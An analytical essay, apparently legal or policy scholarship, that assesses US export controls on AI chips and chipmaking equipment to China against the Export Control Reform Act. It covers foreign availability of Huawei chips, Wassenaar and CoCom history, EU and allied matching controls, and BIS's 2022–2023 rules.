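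The pipeline resembled case B. European manufacturers could build much of what the Soviet Union needed, their governments wanted the gas, and the United States tried to block this supply by claiming authority over goods made in Europe. The episode is a weaker guide to controls on a product that only American companies can make.

Commercial satellites show the slower effect. In 1999 the United States moved communications satellites to its munitions list, which made them much harder to export. European manufacturers began to offer satellites without American parts, and in 2007 China launched one built by Thales Alenia Space. In a survey for the Defense Department that year, American companies reported losing foreign sales because of the rules. The companies had an interest in saying so, and sceptics reply that demand had collapsed after the telecoms crash and that European firms were already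 competitive. The satellites advertised as free of American parts also later turned out to contain controlled American components, and Thales Alenia gave up the product line.

In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption products from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list and exempted them from mandatory foreign availability reviews, an exemption that is still in part 768. He argued that exporting encryption could harm national security even where comparable foreign products were on sale. That may be right for particular buyers, who might have trusted or preferred the American product. But it makes foreign supply irrelevant in the field where exporters complained about it most.

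The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) gives the background to all three cases. Its panel found that Cold War controls had been feasible largely because the Western allies, mainly the United States, developed nearly all the most advanced technology. American companies had lost that lead by the early 1980s. The panel found that controls depend on how few countries can make the product and on whether those countries agree, not that controls fail in general.

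### AI chips at three dates

In October 2022, AI chips were close to case A. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said the company had about 95 percent of the Chinese market shortly before the controls. Its main competitor, AMD, is also American. Huawei had designed its own AI processor, the Ascend 910, but US rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. China could not have met its needs from foreign sources, in either quality or quantity.

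By 2025 there was a serious argument that comparable AI systems were available from foreign sources, and the White House apparently accepted it. Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025), citing a person familiar with the discussions, reported that President Trump decided to allow sales of the H200 after concluding that Huawei already offered systems with similar performance. This was in substance a finding of foreign availability, though it came without a petition, a published notice or the evidence that part 768 would have required. In the rule that followed, BIS instead cited the national security benefits of American leadership in AI.

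Officials had compared Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend chips, with an Nvidia system of 72 Blackwell chips. John Moolenaar (2025), the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, disputed the comparison in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. He accepted that Huawei's system did better on a single-server benchmark, but pointed out that it used more than five times as many chips.

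The dispute is about what the "item" is. Part 768 compares one controlled item with another, so an Ascend chip that does a fifth of the work of a Blackwell chip is not comparable. But a customer buys computing power, and may not mind how many chips supply it if electricity is cheap. The White House reportedly expected Huawei to be able to make "a few million" of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. At the CloudMatrix ratio, three million of them would do the work of roughly 600,000 Blackwells, or somewhat more, which is a lot for a military but not for a national AI industry. The Ascend compares better with the H200, the chip Trump was deciding about, which is older than Blackwell.

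Moolenaar's stronger point was that the 910C relied on foreign parts. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to analyse them, had found that key components came from TSMC and from the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix. TSMC had made nearly three million chips for a Huawei shell company before the US government intervened. If Huawei built the 910C from parts it could no longer buy, past sales are weak evidence of how many it can supply. Moolenaar thought it "far from clear" that China could make the 910C on its own at scale. He was arguing against the H200 sale and chose his evidence accordingly, but the White House's forecast of a few million chips depends on Chinese factories replacing all three suppliers.

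Other estimates from this period also suggest a shortage. Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* quotes an expert, Dawani, who estimated that Nvidia had shipped more than a million of its weaker H20 chips to China since late 2024, five times the projected shipments of Huawei's new Ascend. Dawani also estimated that about 75 percent of the chips used for training AI models in Chinese data centres still ran on Nvidia's CUDA software. These are one person's figures, but the reliance on CUDA matters when judging comparable quality, because developers must rework programs written for CUDA before they can switch.

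Chinese-made chips had passed half of the domestic market by July 2026, according to Li (2026), *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. That autumn, Eric Xu of Huawei said that its Ascend chips now outsold Nvidia's in China, though the company admitted that data on Nvidia's share are hard to collect (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). Some analysts expect domestic chips to reach 90 percent of the market (Tom's Hardware, *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*).

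None of these figures shows that China has enough chips. As in case A, the domestic share rises when the foreign supplier leaves, even if domestic output is small. Performance and production are better measures, but the public data on both are poor. *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart 2026), an article on a small trade site, puts the 910C at 60 to 70 percent of the speed of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, for running language models. It puts the 910C at about one-seventh of the speed of the newer B300 on 4-bit calculations.

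Huawei is working on both weaknesses. Its next chip, the Ascend 960, is due on the market in 2027 and will use memory Huawei developed itself, which would reduce its dependence on South Korea, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). The company is also exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt. Part 768 treats spare production capacity as evidence of sufficient quantity, but exports are only a weak sign of spare capacity here, because a company may sell abroad to win future customers while buyers at home are still waiting.

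Foreign availability in late 2026 therefore depends on how the chips are used. For running trained models, China has a domestic chip that many customers can accept, and a US control on chips of similar performance comes close to the situation Congress warned about. For training the most advanced models, Nvidia still leads even inside China, as the title of Li's article indicates. A single threshold in the regulations covers both uses, so BIS cannot easily treat a chip as available for one and unavailable for the other.

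### Chipmaking equipment, tool by tool

For chipmaking equipment, the answer depends on the type of machine, because a factory needs many types and the suppliers differ for each. The table applies the example to the main types as they stood in 2022.

| Type of tool | Foreign supply in 2022 | Likely effect of a US control alone |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML, Nikon and Canon; no significant US maker | Almost none, unless US rules reach the foreign machines |
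| Coating and developing | Tokyo Electron and Screen, both Japanese | Very little |
| Etching | Tokyo Electron; AMEC and Naura in China for many steps | Close to case B for older chips, stronger for the most advanced |
| Chemical and atomic layer deposition | Tokyo Electron and ASM International | Mixed, depending on the material and the step |
| Physical vapour deposition | Some Japanese and Chinese suppliers, but Applied Materials dominated | Close to case A for advanced chips |
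| Wafer inspection | Several smaller foreign suppliers, but KLA dominated | Close to case A for advanced chips |

A factory cannot work around a missing step, so one tool without a substitute can hold up a production line even if every other machine is available. This is the best argument for acting alone on equipment, since the United States needed to dominate only a few categories that factories could not do without. But the argument justifies controls only on those few tools, not on an American etcher that a factory could replace with a Japanese one.

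Companies raised exactly this point about the October 2022 rule, and BIS answered them in the equipment rule a year later. The results were uneven:

- One control covered machines that deposit tungsten. A commenter said that foreign companies sold such tools and that factories had used the process for more than two decades, including for chips of the 90-nanometre generation. BIS rewrote the control to make it more specific.
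- Another covered machines that lay down very thin films of cobalt. A commenter gave similar reasons, and BIS dropped the control.
- A third covered a type of atomic layer deposition. The commenter again said that foreign tools were available and asked for a narrower definition. BIS declined and said that it would keep studying the matter.
- On cobalt plating, a commenter warned that the definition missed an alternative process and that non-US manufacturers might supply the equipment. BIS widened the control.

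BIS explained the cobalt decision by saying that the control had not been limited to advanced chips. It did not publish a finding about foreign supply for any of the four. Its replies suggest that it treated foreign availability mainly as a sign that a definition was too broad. A tool old enough for many countries to make is probably not specific to advanced chips. This is a sensible way to narrow a rule, but it would overlook a modern Japanese machine that does the same advanced job as an American one.

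One commenter wrote that simpler equipment and components were already widely available in China, so controls on them would fail "even if other countries were to add these controls". The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it gives priority to working with other governments. This did not answer the objection, because allied governments cannot restrict what Chinese companies make for themselves.

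Foreign supply was still a problem three years after the first rule. In its 2025 report to Congress, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that US controls still did not match those of allies, and called this a "particular concern" for chipmaking equipment and components. BIS has therefore acknowledged that the condition described in section 4811(6) exists for some tools.

### Does a near-monopoly escape the warning?

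The simple defence of the 2022 chip controls is that Congress warned about controlling items that are widely available abroad, and Nvidia's best processors were not. This is correct on the text of the Act. It also fits the example, in which a control on a dominant supplier denies the buyer a great deal for each sale lost.

Critics reply that the controls themselves create foreign substitutes. Companies commenting on the October 2022 rule said foreign customers would "design out" American products to avoid the regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) records a similar warning from a member of Congress, whose constituent expected foreign products, including Chinese ones, to replace American products. BIS said it shared the concern about "an unlevel playing field" and had tried to keep the controls focused.

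Later events partly support the critics. The H20's absence from the Chinese market gave Huawei "breathing room", according to Semafor's *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*. Revenue at Biren, a smaller Chinese chip designer, rose almost twentyfold in a year to $183.9 million in the first half of 2026. Hart attributes this to Chinese technology companies moving orders to domestic suppliers after the US tightened its controls.

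But China was also keeping Nvidia out. Beijing told companies to stop buying the H20, citing security concerns, after Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell it. Days after Trump approved the H200, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said that China was rejecting that chip too in favour of its own (Bloomberg, *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says*, 2025). *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) lists China's push for self-reliance and geopolitics among the causes of Nvidia's retreat. Huawei was also selling an AI chip three years before the October 2022 rule. China would therefore probably have built substitutes without the chip controls, though the controls gave its companies a guaranteed market sooner. In the example, the assumption about how much sooner made the difference between 450 and 350 lost sales, and nobody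 has measured this for AI chips.

Demand alone doesn't produce a substitute, either, if SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer, cannot make enough good chips for Huawei to serve its customers. The House committee's letter cites a *Wall Street Journal* report from November 2025 that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity to put Huawei's orders ahead of others. BIS had planned for this constraint by restricting parts for Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment. It defended the restriction in 2023 on the ground that homegrown Chinese tools "would erode the effectiveness" of its other controls.

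The defence of the chip controls based on Nvidia's near-monopoly therefore relies on the equipment controls. Nvidia's lead in China will last only as long as Chinese factories struggle to make rival chips in volume, and that depends on their access to machines that Dutch, Japanese and increasingly Chinese companies also sell.

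## Multilateral agreement: what Wassenaar can and cannot do

The Act's preferred way to bring in other supplier countries is through the multilateral regimes, which for chips means the Wassenaar Arrangement. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany belong to it. So does Russia, but China and Taiwan do not. A common defence of the October 2022 controls is that such a body could never have agreed to them, so the United States had to act alone or with a smaller group.

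### How an item gets onto the list

A member government that wants a new control drafts a proposal with technical thresholds and circulates it to the others. Specialists from the member governments review it in the Experts Group and can narrow the wording or change a threshold. If nobody objects, the members adopt it at their plenary, which normally meets in Vienna around the start of December.

Wassenaar has only a small secretariat, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, and each member has to write each new control into its own regulations. This can take most of a year. The EU's update to reflect the export control regimes' 2023 decisions took effect in November 2024, according to the European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026).

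Wassenaar members have a written set of criteria for what belongs on the dual-use list. Kevin Wolf, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department from 2010 to 2017, described them in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Wolf, 2021). An item must be a "major or key" element in making, using or improving military capabilities. Members also consider whether buyers can get it outside the membership, whether governments can control its export effectively, whether it can be described clearly, and whether another regime already covers it. They are supposed to leave out general commercial materials and components.

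The availability criterion matters for chips because China is not a Wassenaar member. A good Chinese product therefore counts against a listing, as the etching machines did in 2015. As Huawei's processors improve, the case for a Wassenaar control on chips of similar performance weakens.

The lists cover goods, not target countries, so a listed machine needs a licence whether the buyer is in China or Brazil. Each government decides for itself whether to grant it. In practice, a listing can have little effect on trade. The European Commission reported that EU governments authorised dual-use trade worth €77.6 billion in 2024 and refused exports worth €0.2 billion. China was the largest destination, with 25 percent of the value of individual and general authorisations, and equipment for making and testing semiconductors accounted for 9 percent of that value. The refusals somewhat understate the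 effect of listing, because companies may not apply for licences they expect to be refused.

Even if Wassenaar members had adopted the American thresholds exactly, Dutch officials could have kept approving sales of the machines to Chinese factories. To deny China the machines, the United States also needed its allies to agree on licensing policy. Wolf saw that governments could align their licensing decisions on items already on the list without Russia's consent.

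### How CoCom differed

CoCom, the Cold War committee of US allies, started work in January 1950. Its members needed each other's approval for exceptions to their embargo on communist countries, so one government could stop another's sale. The United States also had leverage it lacks today. The Battle Act of 1951 made it US policy to refuse military, economic and financial aid to countries that did not embargo the Soviet Union.

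CoCom's members kept it secret until 1953, when the US government disclosed it because members of Congress were complaining that the allies did too little. In the report disclosing it, which Casey quotes, officials rejected both the American view that cooperation was lacking and the view abroad that Washington had forced controls on unwilling countries. Both complaints have come back in the dispute over chips.

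The United States wanted stricter controls on computers than even CoCom imposed. From 1984, American officials coordinated supercomputer exports with Japan, and later with Canada, under a separate, stricter plan. Side agreements among the main producers of a computing technology therefore predate Wassenaar.

The members dissolved CoCom in 1994, and two years later they founded Wassenaar with Russia and other former opponents. The new regime had unofficial targets but no official ones. Lynn Davis, then a senior State Department official, said in 1996 that every participant had a national policy against selling arms and sensitive military technology to Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. The United States had insisted on this. China was not one of these countries, and in Wolf's account none of the regimes had a mandate to deal with its policies on commercial technology.

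### Was the route closed for chips?

The argument that it was closed has three premises:

1. Russia is a member of Wassenaar.
2. Members change the lists only by consensus, so Russia can block any new control.
3. The regime exists to prevent destabilising build-ups of arms, and strategic competition with China falls outside that purpose.

Wolf made all of these points to the commission in September 2021, a year before the chip rule and five months before Russia invaded Ukraine. He suspected that an attempt to widen the mandate would fail, but wanted to do more research before saying so firmly.

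Russia is a member with a veto, but it is harder to establish how it has used that veto. In January 2024, the European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) repeated reports that Russia had blocked important controls on emerging technologies in Wassenaar. It cited later Senate testimony by Wolf, so it adds little independent evidence. The Commission was more direct the following year in its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), which attributed the small number of changes that the regimes made in 2024 to Russia's behaviour. The Commission is not a Wassenaar member, but 26 of the 27 EU governments are, and they know what happened in the meetings.

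*EU updates dual-use control list*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, goes further and says Russia has used its veto since 2022 to block updates to the Wassenaar list. That is too sweeping if it means all updates. At their first plenary since 2019, held less than eight weeks after the US chip rule, the members adopted new controls on supersonic flight technology and submarine motors and updated the entry for high-performance computers, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022). An update to a computer entry often loosens controls, because ordinary machines keep exceeding the old thresholds, but the new controls needed the consent of Russia, which was a member throughout.

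The 2023 plenary came closest to the subject of the American rules. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023), members agreed on new controls on equipment for producing "certain electronic components" and again updated controls on high-performance electronics. They agreed to less in the next two years. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) lists new controls on items including sub-orbital spacecraft and technology for making metal powders, but its only item on semiconductors is a clarification about coated wafers. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions updates and removals but no new controls. The next plenary is due in December 2026, on the regime's thirtieth anniversary.

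Wassenaar members, including Russia, had also agreed on a significant chip control in December 2021, shortly before the war. It covered software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, which manufacturers were adopting for their most advanced processors. In these transistors the gate, which switches the current on and off, surrounds the channel on all sides, so designers can shrink them without losing control of the current. BIS carried out the members' decisions in an August 2022 rule, which also covered two materials for high-power semiconductors and a technology for more efficient engines. BIS treated all four as Section 1758 technologies.

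The multilateral route had produced a control on leading-edge chip design two months before the United States announced the October rule, but the members had agreed to it before Russia invaded Ukraine. In September 2024, BIS restricted more technology for the same kind of transistor, this time outside Wassenaar. This contrast is better evidence of a deadlock than the general statements about Russia's veto, because the subject was nearly the same both times.

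The premise about the mandate is the weakest of the three. BIS had justified the October 2022 controls by pointing to military uses of advanced chips, and the United States could have justified a proposal the same way. High-performance computers were already on the list. Members had also accepted the chipmaking controls of 2019, so they evidently thought such technology could qualify. Wolf himself pointed out that members decide what the key terms of the mandate mean. He also suggested that if the main producer countries agreed on a proposal first, other members might not oppose it, or might not "notice" that it stretched the usual boundaries.

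Wassenaar's mandate rules out list entries aimed at one country, so members could have listed AI chips for every destination but not for China alone. Opponents of a listing could also have cited the criterion on general commercial goods, since most AI chips go to ordinary data centres.

Russia was one of several possible obstacles. India, Mexico, South Africa and Türkiye are also members, and any of them could have refused to join what looked like an American campaign against China. Removing Russia from the regime would have made agreement easier but would not have guaranteed it.

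Timing is a better argument for acting first than the mandate is. A proposal in early 2022 would have gone to Moscow months before any control took effect, and Chinese companies could have stockpiled in the meantime. Wolf had also warned that companies may move work out of the United States when they expect new controls. This is a good reason not to begin at Wassenaar, but it no longer applies once the American rule is public and there is nothing left to keep secret. By then, though, the United States had openly presented the controls as a restriction on China, so Wolf's quiet approach was no longer realistic.

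The public record does not make clear whether the United States ever proposed its October 2022 thresholds to Wassenaar. Members negotiate in private, and the plenary statements give the results but not the proposals or who made them. Later European and British rules show that members had not adopted broad controls on advanced computing chips through the regime, since governments had to add them by another route. They do not show whether a proposal was rejected or never made. The difference matters for judging the United States under the Act, because proposing the thresholds would have been an attempt to coordinate with the regimes as Congress wished, even if Russia vetoed them, while merely expecting a veto would not. BIS had not classed the October items as Section 1758 technologies, so neither the duty to propose them nor the three-year clause applied.

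### Matching lists outside the regime

On 6 September 2024, BIS created a framework for controls that the United States shares with allies but that no multilateral regime has adopted. It covers items for quantum computing, chipmaking and 3D printing, but not AI processors such as Nvidia's. BIS added 18 entries to its control list, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Issues New Controls on Quantum Computing, Advanced Technologies* (2024).

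BIS requires a licence to export the listed items to every country, for reasons of national security and regional stability, as Covington's *US Implements Plurilateral Export Controls Framework and Additional Controls* (2024) explains. It then waives the requirement, through License Exception Implemented Export Controls, for countries that have enacted similar controls of their own. BIS keeps a table of the eligible countries and items on its website. Eleven days after the rule, it added Denmark, Finland and Japan to the table, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024).

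Under this system, foreign governments have no vote or veto over which items go on the American list, and BIS alone judges whether an ally's controls are similar enough. An ally that takes no action remains subject to the licence requirement, which gives its companies a reason to lobby for a matching control at home. Allies still write their own laws, and some acted before the United States did. Spain, for example, controlled quantum computing and 3D printing items in May 2023.

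Spain's control also shows why the EU needed a common list. Goods move freely inside the EU, so a Spanish company that could not export an item outside the Union could sell it to a customer in a member state without that control, and the customer could then legally export it. The European Commission gave this example in its White Paper and warned of a patchwork of national rules. France, the Netherlands, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden also adopted their own lists, according to Hogan Lovells.

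In the White Paper, the Commission acknowledged that the EU had no legal power to adopt uniform controls independently of the regimes, except in very limited areas. Under Article 17 of the EU's dual-use regulation, the Commission may update the common list to reflect commitments that member states have accepted "as members of" the regimes. Everyone had understood these commitments to mean decisions of the regimes themselves, which Russia could block.

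On 23 May 2025, the governments told the European Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control additional items. The Commission put those items on the EU list in September, while acknowledging that Wassenaar had not yet added some of them to its own. According to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*, the additions included advanced computing chips such as field-programmable logic devices, which customers can reconfigure after manufacture.

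On this reading, a state can accept a commitment as a Wassenaar member even though Wassenaar has decided nothing. That stretches the text of Article 17, most of all for Cyprus, which does not belong to Wassenaar. The European Commission's *Report on the delegation of power to adopt delegated acts* (2026) nevertheless treats the method as a normal use of the Commission's powers and argues for keeping those powers for another five years.

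The EU used the same method again in 2026 and moved closer to the American chip controls. The new list covers equipment for developing and inspecting EUV masks, machines that clean single wafers, and some advanced computing chips with one or more digital processing units, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). It also covers equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium and took effect on 20 November, according to *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from the trade software company AEB.

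Britain has made similar changes. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) attributes some of the new controls to the regimes' 2025 reviews, and those on chipmaking equipment and advanced computing to Britain's "wider international commitments" on national security. The regulations were due to come into force on 1 December, according to the updated notice, which the trade compliance blog Mr. Sanctions reposted as *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026).

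These arrangements combine features of the older bodies, as the table shows.

| | CoCom | Wassenaar | US framework of 2024 | EU additions of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Most NATO members, Japan, Australia | 42 states, including Russia | The United States and countries with similar controls | 27 EU states |
| Who could block a new item | Any member | Any member | No foreign government | Any EU state, by refusing the commitment |
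| Named target | Communist countries | None | None | None |
| Who decides on licences | National governments, with the committee's consent for exceptions | Each member | Each government under its own law | Each EU state |

The newer arrangements have restricted membership, as CoCom did, but like Wassenaar they control listed goods rather than target a particular adversary. They also leave the licensing problem unsolved. If an AI chip is on the EU control list, a European exporter must apply for a licence to sell it to China, but the national authority can still grant one.

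### Proposals for a fifth regime

Some officials and lawyers wanted something more permanent than matching lists. A new multilateral export control regime would be the fifth, if the two nuclear groups are counted as one. In his 2021 testimony, Wolf did not want a fifth regime. He preferred a separate working group for each technology, because different countries lead in semiconductors, biotechnology and aerospace. By May 2022, three months after the invasion, he and Emily Weinstein had published "CoCom's Daughter", which Casey cites among the proposals for a new body on CoCom's model. Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, also favoured a fifth regime that would work alongside the existing four.

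The best argument for a new regime is that allied governments have limited legal authority to impose controls. Most allies can control an item only if a regime has listed it or if it has some connection to weapons, Wolf testified, while ECRA gives the US government much broader authority. An ally may therefore agree with Washington that a machine should be restricted but have no legal basis for restricting it. A standing body with its own list would supply that basis, and officials could also use its meetings to align their licensing decisions. The EU's reinterpretation of Article 17 has partly met this need, at least for items that all 27 governments are willing to accept.

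Wolf's objection about the different groups of producers still holds. Chip controls need Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, but a biotechnology list would need other members. Taiwan is easier to include in a new group than in Wassenaar, and it already belongs to the coalition of 39 governments that coordinates export controls on Russia, according to the European Commission. But that coalition formed in response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and CoCom restricted trade with a military opponent when several members depended on American aid. China, by contrast, is a major customer of the countries that would have to join a new group.

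A closed group also has a strategic weakness. If all its members stop selling, the buyer relies more on suppliers outside the group, which Casey notes may be hostile. For chipmaking equipment, those suppliers would increasingly be Chinese companies.

### Do small-group controls count as multilateral?

In paragraph (5), Congress called multilateral controls "most effective" without defining "multilateral". Courts usually give an undefined word its ordinary meaning. Casey quotes a dictionary that defines "multilateral" as involving more than two nations or parties, and an agreement between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands would meet that definition.

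This reading is also supported by the 1979 Act, on which Congress drew for ECRA, because CoCom was the obvious example of the multilateral agreements that Act referred to. The purpose of the preference supports it too. A buyer's choices depend on whether the main suppliers take part, so a Chinese chip factory has the same options whether or not Mexico and South Africa could have joined the agreement.

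The argument against this reading relies on the rest of the statutory paragraph. In the preceding sentence, Congress wrote that controls should be coordinated with "the multilateral export control regimes". By 2018 this was the standard name for Wassenaar and the three other open regimes, and a word normally keeps its meaning from one sentence to the next. Paragraph (10) of the same section refers to updating "the lists of controlled items" under those regimes, which also fits standing bodies with published lists. Wolf, who supported the Act, likewise calls the regimes multilateral and cooperation among a few producers "plurilateral".

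BIS's rules distinguish many of the September 2024 controls from those of the multilateral regimes by putting them in a separate "900 series" with fewer licence exceptions, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Expands Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor Tech to Secure Industry Leadership* (2024). Beck's *BIS Implements New Controls on Additive Manufacturing, Quantum Computing* reported that BIS hoped to make them multilateral eventually, which implies that it did not think they already were. The EU, by contrast, treated its extra items as commitments that its governments had made as Wassenaar members. It had a practical reason to do so, because the Commission could not have listed them otherwise.

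A deal with two allies is probably not a regime, so it probably does not satisfy the instruction to coordinate with the regimes. The statute's next sentence uses the word "multilateral" on its own, which leaves more room for interpretation. A court could reasonably give the word its ordinary meaning there, because Congress was making a factual claim about what works, and that claim is as true of a small group of suppliers as of a large regime.

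The warning in paragraph (6) concerns controls "applied unilaterally", and a control that the other main suppliers have matched is no longer unilateral in any normal sense. Small-group controls therefore avoid the warning, even if they do not earn the Act's praise for multilateral ones. But a control can begin as one country's decision and become a shared one years later, and the Act has no rule for when to judge it. The United States had a control on AI chips in October 2022, while the EU did not add chips with digital processing units to its common list until November 2026.

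## The chip rules of 2022 to 2025 measured against the Act

Other countries may later adopt a control that BIS first imposed alone, so how the chip rules measure up against the Act depends on the date chosen. The strictest test is to assess each rule as of the day it appeared. This means checking what BIS restricted, how it explained acting alone, whether any partner already had a similar control, and whether BIS had published anything on foreign supply or economic cost.

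### October 2022: a control that BIS called unilateral

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced licence requirements for:

- sales to China of AI chips above a performance threshold, and of computers containing them;
- sales to China of certain machines for making advanced chips;
- sales of certain parts for Chinese supercomputers, and of any US-controlled item that the exporter knew was going to a Chinese factory making advanced chips;
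- work by Americans that would help such factories, even if every machine and part involved was foreign.

Most applicants faced a presumption of denial. BIS promised case-by-case review for equipment going to factories in China owned by companies from the United States or friendly countries. It also wrote two new versions of the foreign direct product rule and widened a third, which applied to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. BIS explained that many supercomputer parts based on American technology are made outside the United States, so ordinary controls would miss them.

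BIS justified the rules on military grounds, writing that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and run surveillance "without regard for basic human rights". It thought China's policy of military-civil fusion made those uses hard to separate from commercial ones. Preventing such uses is the kind of specific security interest that paragraph (6) of section 4811 calls for.

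BIS wrote much less about cooperation. It called the chip control "unilateral" and promised to replace it if a relevant regime adopted controls on the same technology. It made a similar promise about the machines. It did not mention talks with Japan, the Netherlands or anyone else. No other supplier country had a matching set of controls that day, although the Dutch government had been withholding permission to sell EUV machines to China since 2019.

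The promise required little of BIS. Wassenaar leaves licensing to each government, so BIS could have adopted the regime's listing and still refused licences for China. The promise also applied only if a regime acted first, and it did not commit the United States to proposing anything.

The Act calls for "full consideration" of the economic impact before the government uses export controls, though it does not require the government to publish its assessment. BIS wrote that it had extensively considered the technology's role in helping China's military and enabling human rights abuses, rather than the economic impact of its restrictions. The only annual burden it published was paperwork. It expected 1,700 more licence applications a year, about 1,600 of them for chips and computers, at just under half an hour each, or some 830 hours in total. The rule's preamble has no estimate of lost sales.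 BIS treated the rule as exempt from the White House's review of significant regulations, saying it concerned a military or foreign affairs function, and prepared no analysis of the effect on small companies.

BIS gave some thought to supply chains. A temporary licence let American and most other non-Chinese companies keep assembling and testing restricted chips in China until April 2023, if the chips were for customers elsewhere.

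### The decision not to use Section 1758

Section 1758 of the Act gave BIS a procedure that ties new unilateral controls to the multilateral regimes and includes a period for public comment. BIS declined to use it, citing "the urgent need for this rule to counter China's actions". It gave this reason in a single sentence in its discussion of chipmaking machines and offered no separate explanation for chips.

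The urgency was plausible at first, because advance notice would have let Chinese companies stockpile. BIS applied the controls on machines immediately, those on Americans' work five days later and most of those on chips after two weeks. If BIS had waited until the two-month comment period ended, buyers would have had much more time to stockpile.

But the public comments were due by 12 December 2022. Once BIS had them, it could have gone through the Section 1758 procedure while its controls stayed in force. It had also asked for comments on AI and advanced computing in 2018. The U.S. Code allows "interim controls" under section 4817, but only on technologies that the departments have identified. Congress did not specify when in the identification process the comments must come.

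The two routes differ in what they demand of the government:

| | Section 1758 procedure | General powers, as BIS used them |
|---|---|---|
| Public comment | Part of identifying the technology | After BIS announced the control |
| Foreign development, effect on US development, likely effectiveness | The departments must take all of these into account | No equivalent checklist |
| Proposal to the regimes | The State Department must make one | Nobody has to make one |
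| Three years without adoption by a regime | An agency head may decide whether to keep the control | No set point for review |
| Regular reports | At least every 180 days, to Congress and to the committee that screens foreign investment | None specific to the control |

The lack of a proposal to Wassenaar matters most. If the State Department had proposed the October thresholds there in early 2023, the three years would have run out in early 2026, about when BIS eased its policy on the H200. The agency head could still have kept the control, or done nothing. But congressional committees would have learned from the regular reports whether other members had refused the proposal, which the public record leaves unclear.

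The choice may also have been hard to undo. Section 4817 covers only technologies that do not already count as "critical technologies" under other parts of the law on foreign investment screening. Those parts include items that BIS controls for regional stability, the reason it gave in October 2022 for controlling the chips and machines. Read literally, section 4817 and its duty to propose items to the regimes stopped applying to the chips and machines once BIS had listed them. Nothing in the preamble suggests that BIS chose regional stability in order to avoid section 4817.

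For chips, BIS could have made a better argument from section 4817, which does not oblige the Secretary of Commerce to require a licence for the sale of a finished item that the seller generally makes available to its customers. Nvidia's processors fit that description. Congress seems to have had know-how and joint ventures in mind more than standard products. The argument does not work for chipmaking tools, because the exception for equipment excludes machines that a foreign buyer could use to produce critical technologies.

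Section 4817(g) provides that nothing in the Act limits the President's authority under several named statutes "or any other provision of law relating to the control of exports". The quoted words end a list of separate laws, most of them on nuclear energy, and more naturally mean other statutes of that sort than sections 4812 and 4813, the general powers that BIS used. Read literally, they could include those sections and so allow BIS to bypass the procedure. But that reading would also free the general powers from every other limit in the Act, including those that Congress wrote into section 4813 itself.

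However, BIS doesn't need section 4817(g). Under section 4813, the Secretary must keep a list of controlled items and require licences for them, and Congress did not make section 4817 the only way to add a new technology. A challenger could reply that a specific provision normally prevails over a general one, and that the duties in section 4817 mean little if BIS can always use section 4813 instead. This is a fair criticism of BIS's choice, but it would probably fail in court because the D.C. Circuit read the Secretary's general powers broadly in *Changji Esquel*.

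### October 2023: BIS answers its critics

A year later BIS issued two companion rules, one on chips and one on chipmaking equipment.

The first chip rule applied only to processors that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips, and Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers versions with slower connections. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then dropped the connection test. It kept the licence requirement for the whole of China, as the National Law Review noted, and extended it to several dozen other countries. Some were under US arms embargoes, and BIS feared that others could serve as routes to China. In its summary of the chip rule, BIS said it aimed to make the controls "more effective and less burdensome".

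The equipment rule covered more machines and applied to Macau and every country under a US arms embargo. BIS also gave toolmakers in the United States and friendly countries a temporary licence to give them time to find parts suppliers outside the embargoed countries.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received 43 comments on the October 2022 rule as a whole, and many objected that BIS had acted alone. Some cited the Act's preference for multilateral controls and argued that BIS should have secured support first, because foreign machines outside US control could defeat the rule's purpose. BIS replied that it was working with "interagency partners" to obtain regime agreement for all its new controls, and that the Act allowed it to proceed in the meantime. It had imposed the new national security controls "in anticipation of formal multilateral regime adoption".

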